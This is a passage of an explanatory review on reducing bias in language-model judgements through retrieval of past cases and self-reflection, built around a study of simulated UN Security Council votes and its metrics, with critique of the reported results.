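# Retrieving past cases and reflecting on mistakes as ways to correct bias in language-model judgements

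## What a biased judgement is, and how retrieval and reflection are meant to correct it

People increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide whether a post breaks a website's rules, assess customers' claims, forecast armed conflict and grade the answers of other models. The models' mistakes often lean in one direction. Developers can try to train this bias away, but training takes data, money and access to the model's internals. Two other remedies change only the text that the model receives. Retrieval finds similar past cases or other relevant documents and gives them to the model before it judges. Reflection has the model review a judgement and write down what may have gone wrong.

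A simulated vote illustrates the kind of error these remedies are meant to correct. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the texts of 66 draft resolutions that the United Nations Security Council had failed to adopt between 2013 and 2024. They told the model to vote on each as Russia's representative. Russia had actually voted for 32 of the drafts, voted against 32 and abstained on 2. The model voted for 3 and against 63.

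A model that simply knew little about Russian diplomacy would have made mistakes in both directions, wrongly giving Russia some friendly votes and some hostile ones. GPT-4o-mini cast only three votes in favour, so it made at most three mistakes in the friendly direction. This consistent lean is a skew, and it calls for different treatment from random error.

The reason is that random error averages out and skew doesn't. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a judgement as the true value plus two errors: a bias that stays with the judge, and noise that comes out differently each time. Part of the bias may be common to every judge, and no amount of averaging touches that part. The rest varies from judge to judge. If k judges average their scores, the variance of this varying part becomes

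σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is its variance for a single judge and ρ is the correlation between the judges' biases. With ρ at zero, the error shrinks steadily as the panel grows. With ρ at 0.9, which is roughly what one might get from judges with the same training, a panel of twelve removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Its noise, meanwhile, falls to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel becomes much more consistent and stays almost as biased.

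Asking one model the same question twelve times is the extreme case, because every answer carries the same bias. The Russian vote counts above are averages over three runs, and averaging did not remove the bias. Panels of different models do somewhat better, but Arbuzov points out that their errors are correlated too. Shifting the bias requires changing what the model reads or how it reaches its verdict.

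### Two standards of bias

Calling a judgement biased implies a standard for what an unbiased one would be. Two standards are common, and the same judgement can be biased by one but not by the other.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) compares two definitions of bias. The first is the gap between the model's picture of the world and the real world, and the second is the gap between that picture and an ideal world. In the paper's example, a model predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries than for people from developed ones, which matches the statistics. The model is unbiased by the first definition but biased by the second, because the inequality it reproduces shouldn't exist.

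If the standard is matching the record, each person or country has its own right answer, so the right answer for Russia is however Russia voted. Choi and colleagues use this standard for states, reasoning that states pursue different interests and that it would be unrealistic to expect them all to behave alike.

If equal treatment is the standard, people who differ only in something like gender or race should get the same answer. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, describe a typical test question. A board meeting started late because a man and a woman had not arrived on time. Who was the secretary? The story doesn't include this information, so the only correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. To score a model, Zhang and colleagues subtract the number of answers that go against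 the stereotype from the number that follow it, and divide by the number of questions. A score of 0 means the model favours neither direction, and 1 means it follows the stereotype every time. A model could score 0 by refusing to answer any question about men and women, so the test also includes versions of the story that identify the secretary (the man was taking the notes), where "unknown" is wrong.

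The secretary question shows how much the standards can differ. If most secretaries are women, "the woman" is more likely to be right, and someone who cared only about matching the record might well accept it, but the test still counts it as biased.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements like this to an assumption about measurement. They separate what a decision-maker would like to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what the decision-maker can observe, such as grades. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) applies this distinction to college admissions. People who hold that "what you see is what you get" assume that grades reflect ability with little distortion. People who hold that "we are all equal" attribute any difference between groups' grades or test results to biased schools and tests. Grades can't settle which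 view is right, because the data don't measure ability directly.

The same assumption matters a great deal for retrieval, because a store of old decisions may be good evidence of how to decide or a record of earlier decision-makers' mistakes.

Equal treatment doesn't mean identical treatment in every case. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that ignored this difference would get the law wrong. So the standard of equal treatment covers only people who ought to be treated alike in the matter at hand. There is also dispute over whether this standard or the historical record should decide what counts as bias.

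### How retrieval works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method the name most people now use, usually shortened to RAG. The method needs a store of texts, a way to search it, and a model that reads the results.

Their store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of at most 100 words. They ran every passage in advance through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related content get similar lists. When a question comes in, a companion encoder turns it into a list as well, and the system looks for the passages that match it best. It scores a match by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The system then joins the top five or ten passages to the question and gives them to the language model, which uses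 them to write its answer.

A system can instead search by counting shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. Lewis and colleagues found that this older technique did better than their encoders on a fact-checking test full of names of people and places.

Their version involved some training, which adjusted the question encoder and the answering model to work well together. Many current systems skip that step. The pipeline that Zhang and colleagues study uses existing models unchanged, fetches the ten closest documents and pastes them in next to the question. Anyone who can write to a model can try retrieval in that form.

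Adding text to a model's prompt can correct its judgement without changing its weights, which are the numbers set by training. The weights define a very large calculation that takes in the prompt, meaning all the text the model has received, and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Changing the prompt therefore changes the probabilities. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a fact or a pattern from its prompt in this way. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt, so the system has to retrieve again for the next question.

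Lewis and colleagues showed this with political leaders. They listed 82 positions whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one store from each year's Wikipedia, and asked the same model who held each position, using each store in turn. Its accuracy was 70% for the 2016 leaders with the 2016 store and 68% for the 2018 leaders with the 2018 store. When the store and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other.

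That is close to the simplest case, since the passages state the answer and the question has only one. Even so, the model still uses what it learned in training. On a standard set of search-engine questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so it must have drawn at least partly on its training. A bias learned in training likewise still affects the judgement alongside the retrieved text, and the method doesn't guarantee that the text will outweigh it.

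### Past cases and background documents

Lewis and colleagues retrieved documents that contain evidence. They contrast this with systems that retrieve an earlier input and its output, then adapt that output to the new input. This distinction is important for correcting bias.

A model deciding whether a website should remove a post might retrieve a background document, such as the site's policy or an article explaining a slang term in the post. It might also retrieve a past case, which would be a similar earlier post together with the moderators' decision about it. Both can help the model understand the question, but the past case also includes an answer, which may be mistaken or unfair. The moderators may have misread the earlier post, or they may have been harsher on some groups than on others.

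This gives the model two ways to use a past case. It can compare the facts and work out whether the same reasoning applies, or it can copy the outcome. It is often impossible to tell from the final decision alone which the model did.

*Case Law Grounding* (2023) borrows its approach to past cases from the courts, where judges turn to earlier rulings when the written law is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The procedure has three steps: find past cases that might be relevant, select the ones that really serve as precedents, and use those precedents to reach a judgement. People can follow it with an interactive tool, and a language model can follow it through prompts that ask it to reason step by step. Selection is a separate step because a similarity search may return a post on the same topic, in similar words, that differs on the point that decides the case. For example, a search can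 rate a post quoting a comedian's use of an insult as nearly identical to a post that directs the insult at someone.

### How reflection works

The best-known version of reflection is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to help language models complete tasks and did not address bias. An actor model attempts the task, and an evaluator, which can be another model or a simple rule, scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a third model reads the transcript and writes a short note about what went wrong. The actor then tries the same task again with the note in its prompt. The system keeps only the last one to three notes, and the models' weights do not change.

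In one of their examples, the model has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated bedroom. On the first attempt, it found the mug beside the lamp on desk 1, but it took the mug to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp where there was no lamp, and the attempt failed. In its note, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The method eventually solved 130 of 134 such household tasks.

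From this feedback, the model learned only that it had failed, not what it should have done. Still, some feedback seems necessary. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% with the full method, in which it wrote tests for its own code, ran them and reflected on the results. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflection, it solved 52%. They suggest that the model could no longer tell whether its code already worked, so it made harmful edits. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the difference between 60% and 52% is only four problems.

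Work on bias has had to adapt reflection, because the judgements that matter usually can't be retried. Nobody knows how Russia will vote on a new draft resolution until it votes. But a model can practise on cases that are already settled. In a rehearsal, it judges a past case before it is shown the recorded outcome, then compares its guess with the outcome and writes down why it erred. Those notes go into the prompt for the new case. Choi and colleagues combined this method, reflection with outcomes, with retrieval in their Security Council experiment.

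Correcting a bias in new cases requires more general notes than the original method did. In the bedroom, the model's most useful note recorded where the lamp stood, which wouldn't help in any other room. A note about a past vote helps with the next vote only if it identifies something the two have in common, such as a government's settled view of sanctions. The success of *Reflexion* on repeated attempts is therefore only indirect evidence that reflection can correct a bias in new cases.

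In reflection without outcomes, the model reviews its judgement without any new information about the right answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to judge models, which are language models that grade or compare answers. The judge picks the better of two answers, checks its verdict for a particular bias, such as a preference for the longer answer or for one that cites an invented study, and then decides again. Any improvement has to come from knowledge that the model already had but failed to use the first time.

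Whether a model has such knowledge probably depends on the task. When asked, it may be able to recognise that length is no sign of quality. Reflection is less promising for forecasts. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested a model on predicting whether fighting would escalate in 310 cases from five countries, and then on reconsidering its predictions using the same evidence. With a general instruction to reflect, the model's score went from 0.278 to 0.296 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

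### Weighted F1, and why less skew can mean lower accuracy

Choi and colleagues score simulated votes with a measure called weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It starts with a separate score for each possible outcome. For votes in favour, that score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a vote in favour that the model predicted correctly. A false alarm is a vote in favour that the model predicted but that did not occur, and a miss is a vote in favour that it failed to predict. The same formula gives separate scores for votes against and abstentions. Weighted F1 is the average of the three scores, each weighted by how often that outcome occurred.

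Suppose a country cast ten votes, six in favour and four against, and a model predicts "in favour" every time. For votes in favour, the model has six hits, four false alarms and no misses, so its F1 score is 12/16, or 0.75, while its F1 score for votes against is zero. Its weighted F1 is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45.

Another model gets the totals right, with six votes in favour and four against, but only three of its votes in favour and one of its votes against match the real ones. Its F1 scores are 6/12, or 0.50, for votes in favour and 2/8, or 0.25, for votes against. Its weighted F1 is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40.

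The lazy model scores higher than the other model, even though it has an obvious skew and the other has none. Weighted F1 measures how well a model predicts individual votes, so a model that simply favours the more common outcome can score higher than one whose guesses are balanced but poor.

A measure of skew must track the direction of each mistake, and Choi and colleagues introduced one that does in their 2026 benchmark. A model gets +1 when it predicts a vote in favour and the country voted against, and −1 for the reverse. A mistake involving an abstention scores +0.5 or −0.5, depending on its direction. Opposite mistakes cancel, so the sum depends only on the total numbers of each kind of vote predicted and cast.

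| Model | F1, in favour | F1, against | Weighted F1 | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always votes in favour | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 | +4 |
| Right totals, mostly wrong votes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini's signed score on the Russian votes was −30. A correction that only brought its totals into line would move that score to zero, but might not make the model any better at predicting a particular vote. A model can also become more accurate while still leaning in one direction. A claim that retrieval or reflection "reduced bias" is therefore incomplete if it relies on only the signed score or only accuracy.

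### Three views of the two methods

Researchers disagree about how retrieval and reflection affect bias. One view is that models misjudge because they lack knowledge of how similar cases were decided, which past cases supply. *Case Law Grounding* takes this view, proposing that old decisions can guide new ones where written rules don't settle the matter. Yin and colleagues argue instead that the strongest models already contain knowledge of common biases but don't apply it until asked, so a model can find the bias in its own verdict. A third view is that both methods leave the bias in place or add to it. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving stereotyped documents made models' answers more stereotyped, even when the models had shown little bias on their own. A model may also review its own verdict with the same bias that produced it.

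## Showing a model the record and its own mistakes: votes in the UN Security Council

The strongest evidence for combining the two methods comes from the Security Council experiment by Choi and colleagues, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. After GPT-4o-mini practised on similar past drafts and reflected on its wrong guesses, its weighted F1 score when playing Russia rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and its scores when playing the United Kingdom and China rose by nearly as much. But the same procedure made the other three models tested slightly worse on average.

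### The votes and the models

Choi and colleagues took their data from the UN's digital library. The data cover 2013 to 2024 and contain 515 resolutions that the Council adopted and 66 drafts that it did not. Each record has the full text, the date, every member's vote and the speeches in which delegates explained their votes afterwards. Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read each text and add a summary, a list of the actions it calls for, the region and countries it concerns, and keywords.

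A draft needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. An adopted resolution therefore never includes a vote against from a permanent member. A model that always voted in favour would do well on adopted resolutions without knowing anything about the countries, so Choi and colleagues tested the models only on the 66 drafts that failed and used the adopted resolutions only as past cases. Only the permanent members had enough votes to study. Each voted on all 66 failed drafts, while countries with temporary seats voted on about ten on average.

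The four models came from companies in countries that are permanent members of the Council. GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B are American, Mistral Small is French and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B is Chinese. Choi and colleagues prompted each model to consider the interest of the country it was playing. They also asked the models to compare and rank the five countries directly, but tried their correction only on the votes.

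### How the method works

The method starts by looking for past cases. For each new draft, a program compares its labels with those of every earlier text and computes a score:

score = 2 (if the region is the same) + 1 × (target countries in common) + 0.1 × (keywords in common)

Very general labels, such as "Member States", don't count. The program gives the model at most two past cases: the highest-scoring adopted resolution and the highest-scoring failed draft. Each must score more than 3 and predate the new draft.

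This search is much cruder than the encoders that Lewis and colleagues used. A past case from the same region with one country in common scores exactly 3, which isn't enough, so it also needs a shared keyword. A case that shares only keywords would need 31 of them. In practice the program finds earlier texts about the same conflict. It would miss a draft that proposed the same kind of sanctions against a country on another continent, even if Russia objected to both for the same reason.

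The model then rehearses on the past cases, starting with the older one. It reads the full text and votes on it. To reflect on that vote, it receives its own vote, the country's recorded vote, the summary and list of actions, and the delegate's speech if there is one, and it writes a note on what it misjudged. The program saves the note in a history, along with the summary, the actions and both votes. If there is another past case, the model reads this history before rehearsing on that case, so it can apply what it learned from the first mistake.

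Finally, the model votes on the new draft with the whole history in its prompt. The history doesn't include the delegates' speeches, so a speech can inform the final vote only through what the model wrote about it. If no past case scored above 3, the history is empty and the model votes unaided. That probably happened most with the earliest drafts, which had few predecessors in the data.

### Working through one draft

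On 25 October 2023, the Council voted on S/2023/795, a Russian draft that called for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza. It failed, with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. France abstained. In the data, the draft's region is the Middle East, its target countries are Israel and Palestine, and its keywords include "humanitarian ceasefire" and "Gaza Strip".

Two drafts that failed in the previous nine days are obvious candidates for a past case. France voted against an earlier Russian ceasefire draft on 16 October, as UN News reported in *Security Council rejects Russian resolution on Gaza* (2023). Two days later, France supported a Brazilian draft that the United States vetoed, according to UN News' *Israel-Gaza crisis* (2023). The Council voted on a US draft on the same day as S/2023/795, according to UN News' *Gaza crisis* (2023), so the date rule excludes it.

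Suppose that GPT-4o-mini gave both earlier drafts the same region and target countries as the new one. Each would score 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 before keywords, so the keywords would decide which ranked higher. If the Russian text shared three keywords with the new draft and the Brazilian text shared two, the Russian text would score 4.3 and the Brazilian 4.2. A model playing France would then be shown that France had voted against. If the Brazilian text shared one more keyword, it could tie with the Russian text, and the model might instead be shown that France had voted in favour.

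Neither vote was the right answer for S/2023/795, so the model would have to infer what had changed. The Russian text of 16 October didn't mention Hamas, but the new one condemned the group's attacks. That removed one objection, but in the speech stored with S/2023/795, the French delegate complained that the draft didn't call the Hamas attack terrorism and that Russia hadn't opened the text to negotiation. The model isn't given this speech when it votes, because the speech belongs to the draft under test.

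In an example from Choi and colleagues, the adopted past case is resolution 2334 of December 2016, which condemned Israeli settlements. The new case is a Gaza draft that the United Arab Emirates presented on 8 December 2023, demanding a ceasefire and the release of all hostages (United Nations, 2023). Russia voted in favour. GPT-4o-mini, playing Russia unaided, voted against, partly on the grounds that the text could seem biased against Israel, an odd concern to attribute to Russia. In the corrected version, the model first guessed Russia's vote on resolution 2334, and again chose a vote against. After learning that Russia had voted in favour and reflecting on its mistake, it voted for the Gaza draft.

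The example illustrates the method well but is not a demanding test of it. The past vote and the right answer were both "in favour", so a model that copied the past vote would also have succeeded.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives each model's weighted F1, multiplied by 100, before and after the correction.

| Model | US | UK | France | Russia | China | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
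| GPT-4o-mini | 60 → 59 | 43 → 60 | 49 → 52 | 41 → 59 | 28 → 44 | 44.2 → 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 → 56 | 41 → 47 | 49 → 48 | 72 → 54 | 50 → 52 | 53.2 → 51.4 |
| Mistral Small | 44 → 40 | 51 → 46 | 56 → 48 | 44 → 37 | 38 → 43 | 46.6 → 42.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48 → 47 | 50 → 50 | 52 → 48 | 60 → 58 | 59 → 52 | 53.8 → 51.0 |

Of the 20 scores, 8 rose, 11 fell and 1 stayed the same. The overall average barely moved, from 49.5 to 50.0.

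Choi and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves both GPT-4o-mini and Llama. The table supports this only for GPT-4o-mini, which gained 16 to 18 points on three countries and lost just one point on the United States. Llama improved slightly on three countries but lost 18 points on Russia, where it had been by far the best of the four models, and its average fell.

A rough calculation suggests taking four of these changes seriously, namely GPT-4o-mini's gains on the United Kingdom, Russia and China, and Llama's loss on Russia. No other score moved by more than 8 points. With 66 drafts, each vote is worth about 1.5 points of accuracy. Suppose a method with no real effect changed whether the model was right on 20 drafts, and each change was as likely to help as to hurt. The score would typically move by about 7 points, and occasionally by 13 or more. This is only a rough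 guide because the scores are weighted F1, not accuracy. Mistral and Qwen declined on eight of their ten scores, which looks like a real if modest pattern, but all ten scores come from the same 66 drafts, so they are not independent evidence.

### What past cases and reflection each contributed

Choi and colleagues also ran the method on GPT-4o-mini and Llama without the written reflections. The models apparently still rehearsed, and the history still showed their guesses next to the recorded votes. In another variation, they kept the reflections but retrieved up to two past cases from each pool instead of one. The scores below are averages over the five countries, and the unaided row comes from the main results.

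| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.442 | 0.532 |
| Past cases, no written reflection | 0.509 | 0.459 |
| Past cases and reflection | 0.549 | 0.519 |
| Twice as many past cases, and reflection | 0.528 | 0.521 |

Reflection raised the score by 0.040 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.060 for Llama, so Choi and colleagues call its role critical. But they compare the version with reflection only to the version without it, and including the models' unaided scores changes how these gains should be interpreted.

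Showing GPT-4o-mini past cases with their recorded votes raised its score by 0.067, and adding reflection raised it further. The past cases accounted for more than half of the total improvement. For Llama, past cases alone lowered the score by 0.073. Adding reflection recovered most of that loss but left the score slightly below where it started.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from reflecting. The delegate's speech enters the process only at the reflection step, so removing that step also removes the speech. A French delegate's speech explaining France's reasons is very useful evidence about France, and a model might do just as well if the program pasted the speech into the history without asking for reflection. Choi and colleagues didn't test that version. They also didn't repeat the comparison with Mistral or Qwen, so their results don't show which part of the method hurt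 those two models.

### Did the longer prompt cause the losses?

Choi and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Qwen got worse because the method makes the prompt longer. Language models often do worse with long prompts, and the researchers note that earlier research found OpenAI's GPT models better at handling them than the Mistral and Qwen families.

Some evidence suggests that even a moderately longer input can reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took problems that models could solve and inserted irrelevant text between the problem and the question. They tested small Llama and Mistral models with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and checked that the models could still copy out the problem. Much of the loss in accuracy appeared within the first 7,000 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that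 models read. At that length, the Llama model lost more than half of its accuracy at adding three numbers from a list, although it could nearly always repeat the list. Larger models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o had no trouble with the addition task but lost about 7 points on school mathematics.

The prompts in the voting experiment were probably a few thousand tokens long, since the history contains summaries and notes instead of full texts. That is far below the 32,000-token limit that *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) gives for Mistral Small 3, but it may be long enough to affect the model's answers. The comparison with Du and colleagues' work is inexact because they added useless text, whereas a history of similar votes ought to help.

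The explanation accounts less well for which models gained and which lost. To show that GPT models handle length better, Choi and colleagues cite *RULER* (2024), a set of long-prompt tests. *RULER* compared GPT-4 with Qwen2 and a different Mistral model, none of which they used. GPT-4 and Qwen2 scored about the same on question answering at 4,000 tokens (79.0 and 80.8), and GPT-4 did clearly better only at 64,000 tokens and beyond.

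The order is reversed for the models that Choi and colleagues did use. Qwen's developers ran the same kind of test for their *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and found Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of GPT-4o-mini at every length from 4,000 tokens (97.7 against 95.0) to 128,000 (88.4 against 65.8). Developers have an interest in flattering results, but GPT-4o-mini also does poorly on other tests. *NOLIMA* (2025) tests whether models can find information that shares no wording with the question, and GPT-4o-mini's performance dropped substantially before the prompt reached 1,000 tokens. If long prompts were the problem, GPT-4o-mini should have been among the models that suffered, but it gained the most.

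Mistral doesn't fit well either. Its successor, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 37.3 on the long documents of *LongBench Pro* (2026), ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 31.9, yet Mistral lost more than Llama did in the voting experiment. This is weaker evidence than the Qwen comparison, because the successor may handle long documents better than the version Choi and colleagues tested.

The paper's own comparison of versions also casts doubt on the length explanation. Adding reflections makes the history longer and raised both models' scores. Doubling the number of past cases makes it even longer, but Llama's score stayed the same and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 0.021. The length explanation wasn't meant to cover these two models, but their results show that the content of the extra text can matter more than its length.

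Research on current models suggests the same. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the texts grew longer, scores fell sharply when the relevant evidence was scattered through the text, but stayed fairly stable when it was all in one place. A voting history is far shorter than these texts and its evidence is in a single block, so length is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for a current model. Length may well have contributed to Mistral's losses, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini improved while Qwen declined.

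### Low scores rose and high scores fell

The starting scores are a better guide to which scores rose. Seven of the 20 started below 45. Five of these seven rose, and the average change across all seven was +7 points. Of the other 13, only three rose, and the average change was −3. The correlation between the starting score and the change is about −0.76.

Chance would produce some of this, because a score that is low partly through bad luck tends to be higher the next time, and a lucky high score tends to fall. But luck alone would leave the second set of scores about as spread out as the first. Instead, the range narrowed from 28–72 before the correction to 37–60 after it, and the standard deviation fell from 9.3 points to 6.3.

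The past cases may have given every model roughly the same evidence, which was only good enough for middling predictions. That would help a model with a badly mistaken picture of a country and harm one that already had a better picture. The clearest example is Russia, where GPT-4o-mini went from 41 to 59 and Llama from 72 to 54, narrowing the gap between them from 31 points to 5. Llama may have abandoned sound judgements about particular drafts because a past vote pointed the other way.

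However, models with low starting scores didn't always improve. Mistral began at 44 on both the United States and Russia, and got worse on both. It may have been less able to use the past cases, perhaps because of their length.

Anyone using the method would therefore need to measure the unaided model on each country separately first. Llama already did well on Russia without the correction, but it scored only 41 on the United Kingdom, where the correction seems to have helped somewhat.

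### Models that did well without the correction

Choi and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They gave neither model any past cases. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 54.6 over the five countries, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini with the full correction. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.8. It scored higher than every corrected model on four countries and one point lower than the corrected GPT-4o-mini on the fifth, the United Kingdom.

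| Model, unaided | US | UK | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 65 | 44 | 46 | 62 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 59 | 61 | 69 | 67 |

These results inspired the method. Choi and colleagues argued that if reasoning makes models less biased, an ordinary model should also benefit from reasoning about its mistakes. But this is a quite different kind of reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the draft it is judging, whereas the corrected models reasoned about earlier drafts whose recorded votes they were shown. It's also hard to know whether reasoning is why DeepSeek-R1 did better, since it is much larger than Llama, Mistral or Qwen and may simply have learned more about diplomacy in training.

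Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give some reason for doubt in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*. They had models without this kind of training vote as Council members, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's separate accuracies on votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.333. GPT-4o scored 0.677, and DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, scored 0.668. So models can do fairly well at this task without long reasoning. Size doesn't clearly explain the scores either, because a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters scored 0.699. All these figures are uncertain because the data had only 16 votes against, which determine a third of each score.

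Choi and colleagues didn't apply their method to the reasoning models. It might improve them further, but if past cases pull every model towards the same middling level, the method would be more likely to hurt DeepSeek-R1 than help it. Switching to a stronger model improved predictions more than correcting a weak one did.

### How far the results can be trusted

Sixty-six votes per country is a small sample, and the drafts are not fully independent. Five of them are Gaza drafts that failed within eight weeks in late 2023. A country's reasons for its vote on one usually bear on the others, so whether a model understands France's position on Gaza can affect its accuracy on several votes. Failed drafts are also unusual, making up only 11% of the texts in the data, so the method might do better or worse on drafts that pass.

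The consistency checks also have a problem. Choi and colleagues measured how well the three runs of each test agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the extended version of the paper, they write that 29 of the 30 unaided combinations of model and country passed their threshold of 0.40. But in their table, seven fall below it, including all five for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.21 to 0.26. The values for the other statistic in those five rows are 4.321, 3.456, 6.789, 5.678 and 8.912, so the rows may contain placeholders that nobody replaced. Either way, it's uncertain how steady GPT-4o-mini's unaided votes were, and the main positive result uses them as its baseline.

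The method also gives the models some false information. The program looks up how the country voted on failed drafts, but for adopted resolutions it records every permanent member as having voted in favour, which is wrong whenever one of them abstained. In the paper's own example, the past case is Resolution 2334, which fourteen members voted for while the United States abstained, according to the United Nations' press release *Israel's Settlements Have No Legal Validity, Constitute Flagrant Violation of International Law* (2016). A model playing Russia would get the right vote from the program, but a model playing the United States would get a vote in favour and then have to explain it using a speech defending an abstention.

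This error probably affects Russia and China the most. In records going back to 1994, Liang and colleagues counted 68 drafts sponsored by the United States that Russia voted against or abstained on, and 52 for China. Choi and colleagues' data include the true votes, so the error would be easy to correct, and correcting it might improve the method.

A harder problem is that the models may have seen the results of these votes in training. The Council's votes are public and widely reported, and most of the 66 took place before the developers finished collecting training data. The date rule keeps later votes out of the prompt, but it can't remove what a model has already learned. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.675 on votes from before its training data ended in October 2023 and 0.528 on later ones. GPT-4o may have remembered the earlier results, but the later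 votes may also have been harder to predict, and with so few votes against, part of the gap may be chance.

GPT-4o-mini clearly wasn't reproducing Russia's votes from its training data when it voted against 63 of the 66 drafts. But a description of one Gaza vote could have led it to draw on news reports about the next, in which case part of the improvement would come from recall. If so, the method would help less with drafts that the Council hasn't voted on yet, which is where a prediction would be useful. Testing the models only on votes held after their training would settle this, but very few of the 66 are recent enough.

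Finally, all of these models are now old, but newer ones still differ widely in how they respond to UN resolutions. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted, and told them to judge the content without representing any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.8% and a DeepSeek model 37.8%. Because the models weren't representing countries, the results don't show how well they would play Russia or France. But the models differ so much that there is little reason to expect one correction to suit them all.

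## The case for retrieval: past decisions and outside documents as correctives

*CatRAG* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) motivates its method with an example in which someone tells a language model that a friend has lost their job and asks what work the friend should look for. The model suggests software development or data science if the friend seems to live in a developed country, and construction or cleaning if the country is a developing one, although the question contains nothing about the friend's qualifications. Ranjan and colleagues blame this partly on associations inside the model and partly on missing evidence, without which the model relies on a stereotype. Retrieval is meant to give the model relevant material to use instead.

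The argument for retrieval is most plausible when the model could be missing specific information. Past moderation decisions could show what a community tolerates, which written rules describe only roughly, and an outside document could show who wrote a quotation. It's less obvious what a document could add to a stereotype test in which the right answer is that nobody can tell.

### Past decisions instead of written rules

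Chen and Zhang tested the three-step procedure of *Case Law Grounding* on five groups. Three were the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask for verdicts on personal conflicts). For these, the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment, and the right answer was what the moderators had done. The other two were groups of people who had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Members of both groups often saw toxic posts, but only one group's members had been targets of them. For these groups, the right answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

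In one version, GPT-4 Turbo read the written rules and gave a verdict. In the other, a program found the 15 most similar past cases. The model considered each one separately, along with its recorded outcome, and classified it as a precedent or not. The outcomes of the chosen precedents then decided the new case.

Precedents raised accuracy by 20.8 and 23.6 points on the toxicity ratings, 23.9 points on r/Coronavirus and 32.9 points on r/Games. The gain on r/AmItheAsshole was 10.6 points, which could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators are unusually lenient about doubtful comments, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

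These are big gains, but the model never gave a verdict of its own in the precedent version. Any bias it had could affect the result only through its choice of precedents, so part of the improvement may come from not letting the model make the final decision. Chen and Zhang could check this only with people, because the 15 cases didn't fit into the model's prompt together. Their human participants followed the same procedure and then also gave a free verdict. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped people, the free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. On r/AmItheAsshole, only the free verdicts beat the rules. The human samples were small, with a single batch of ten comments for r/Coronavirus. Still, if models resemble people in this respect, pasting past cases into a prompt would produce much smaller gains.

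The number of retrieved cases also matters. With only one or three, accuracy was unpredictable, and on r/Games it was still rising at ten cases. The Security Council experiment, which had uneven results, gave models at most two past cases.

### When the model keeps the final decision

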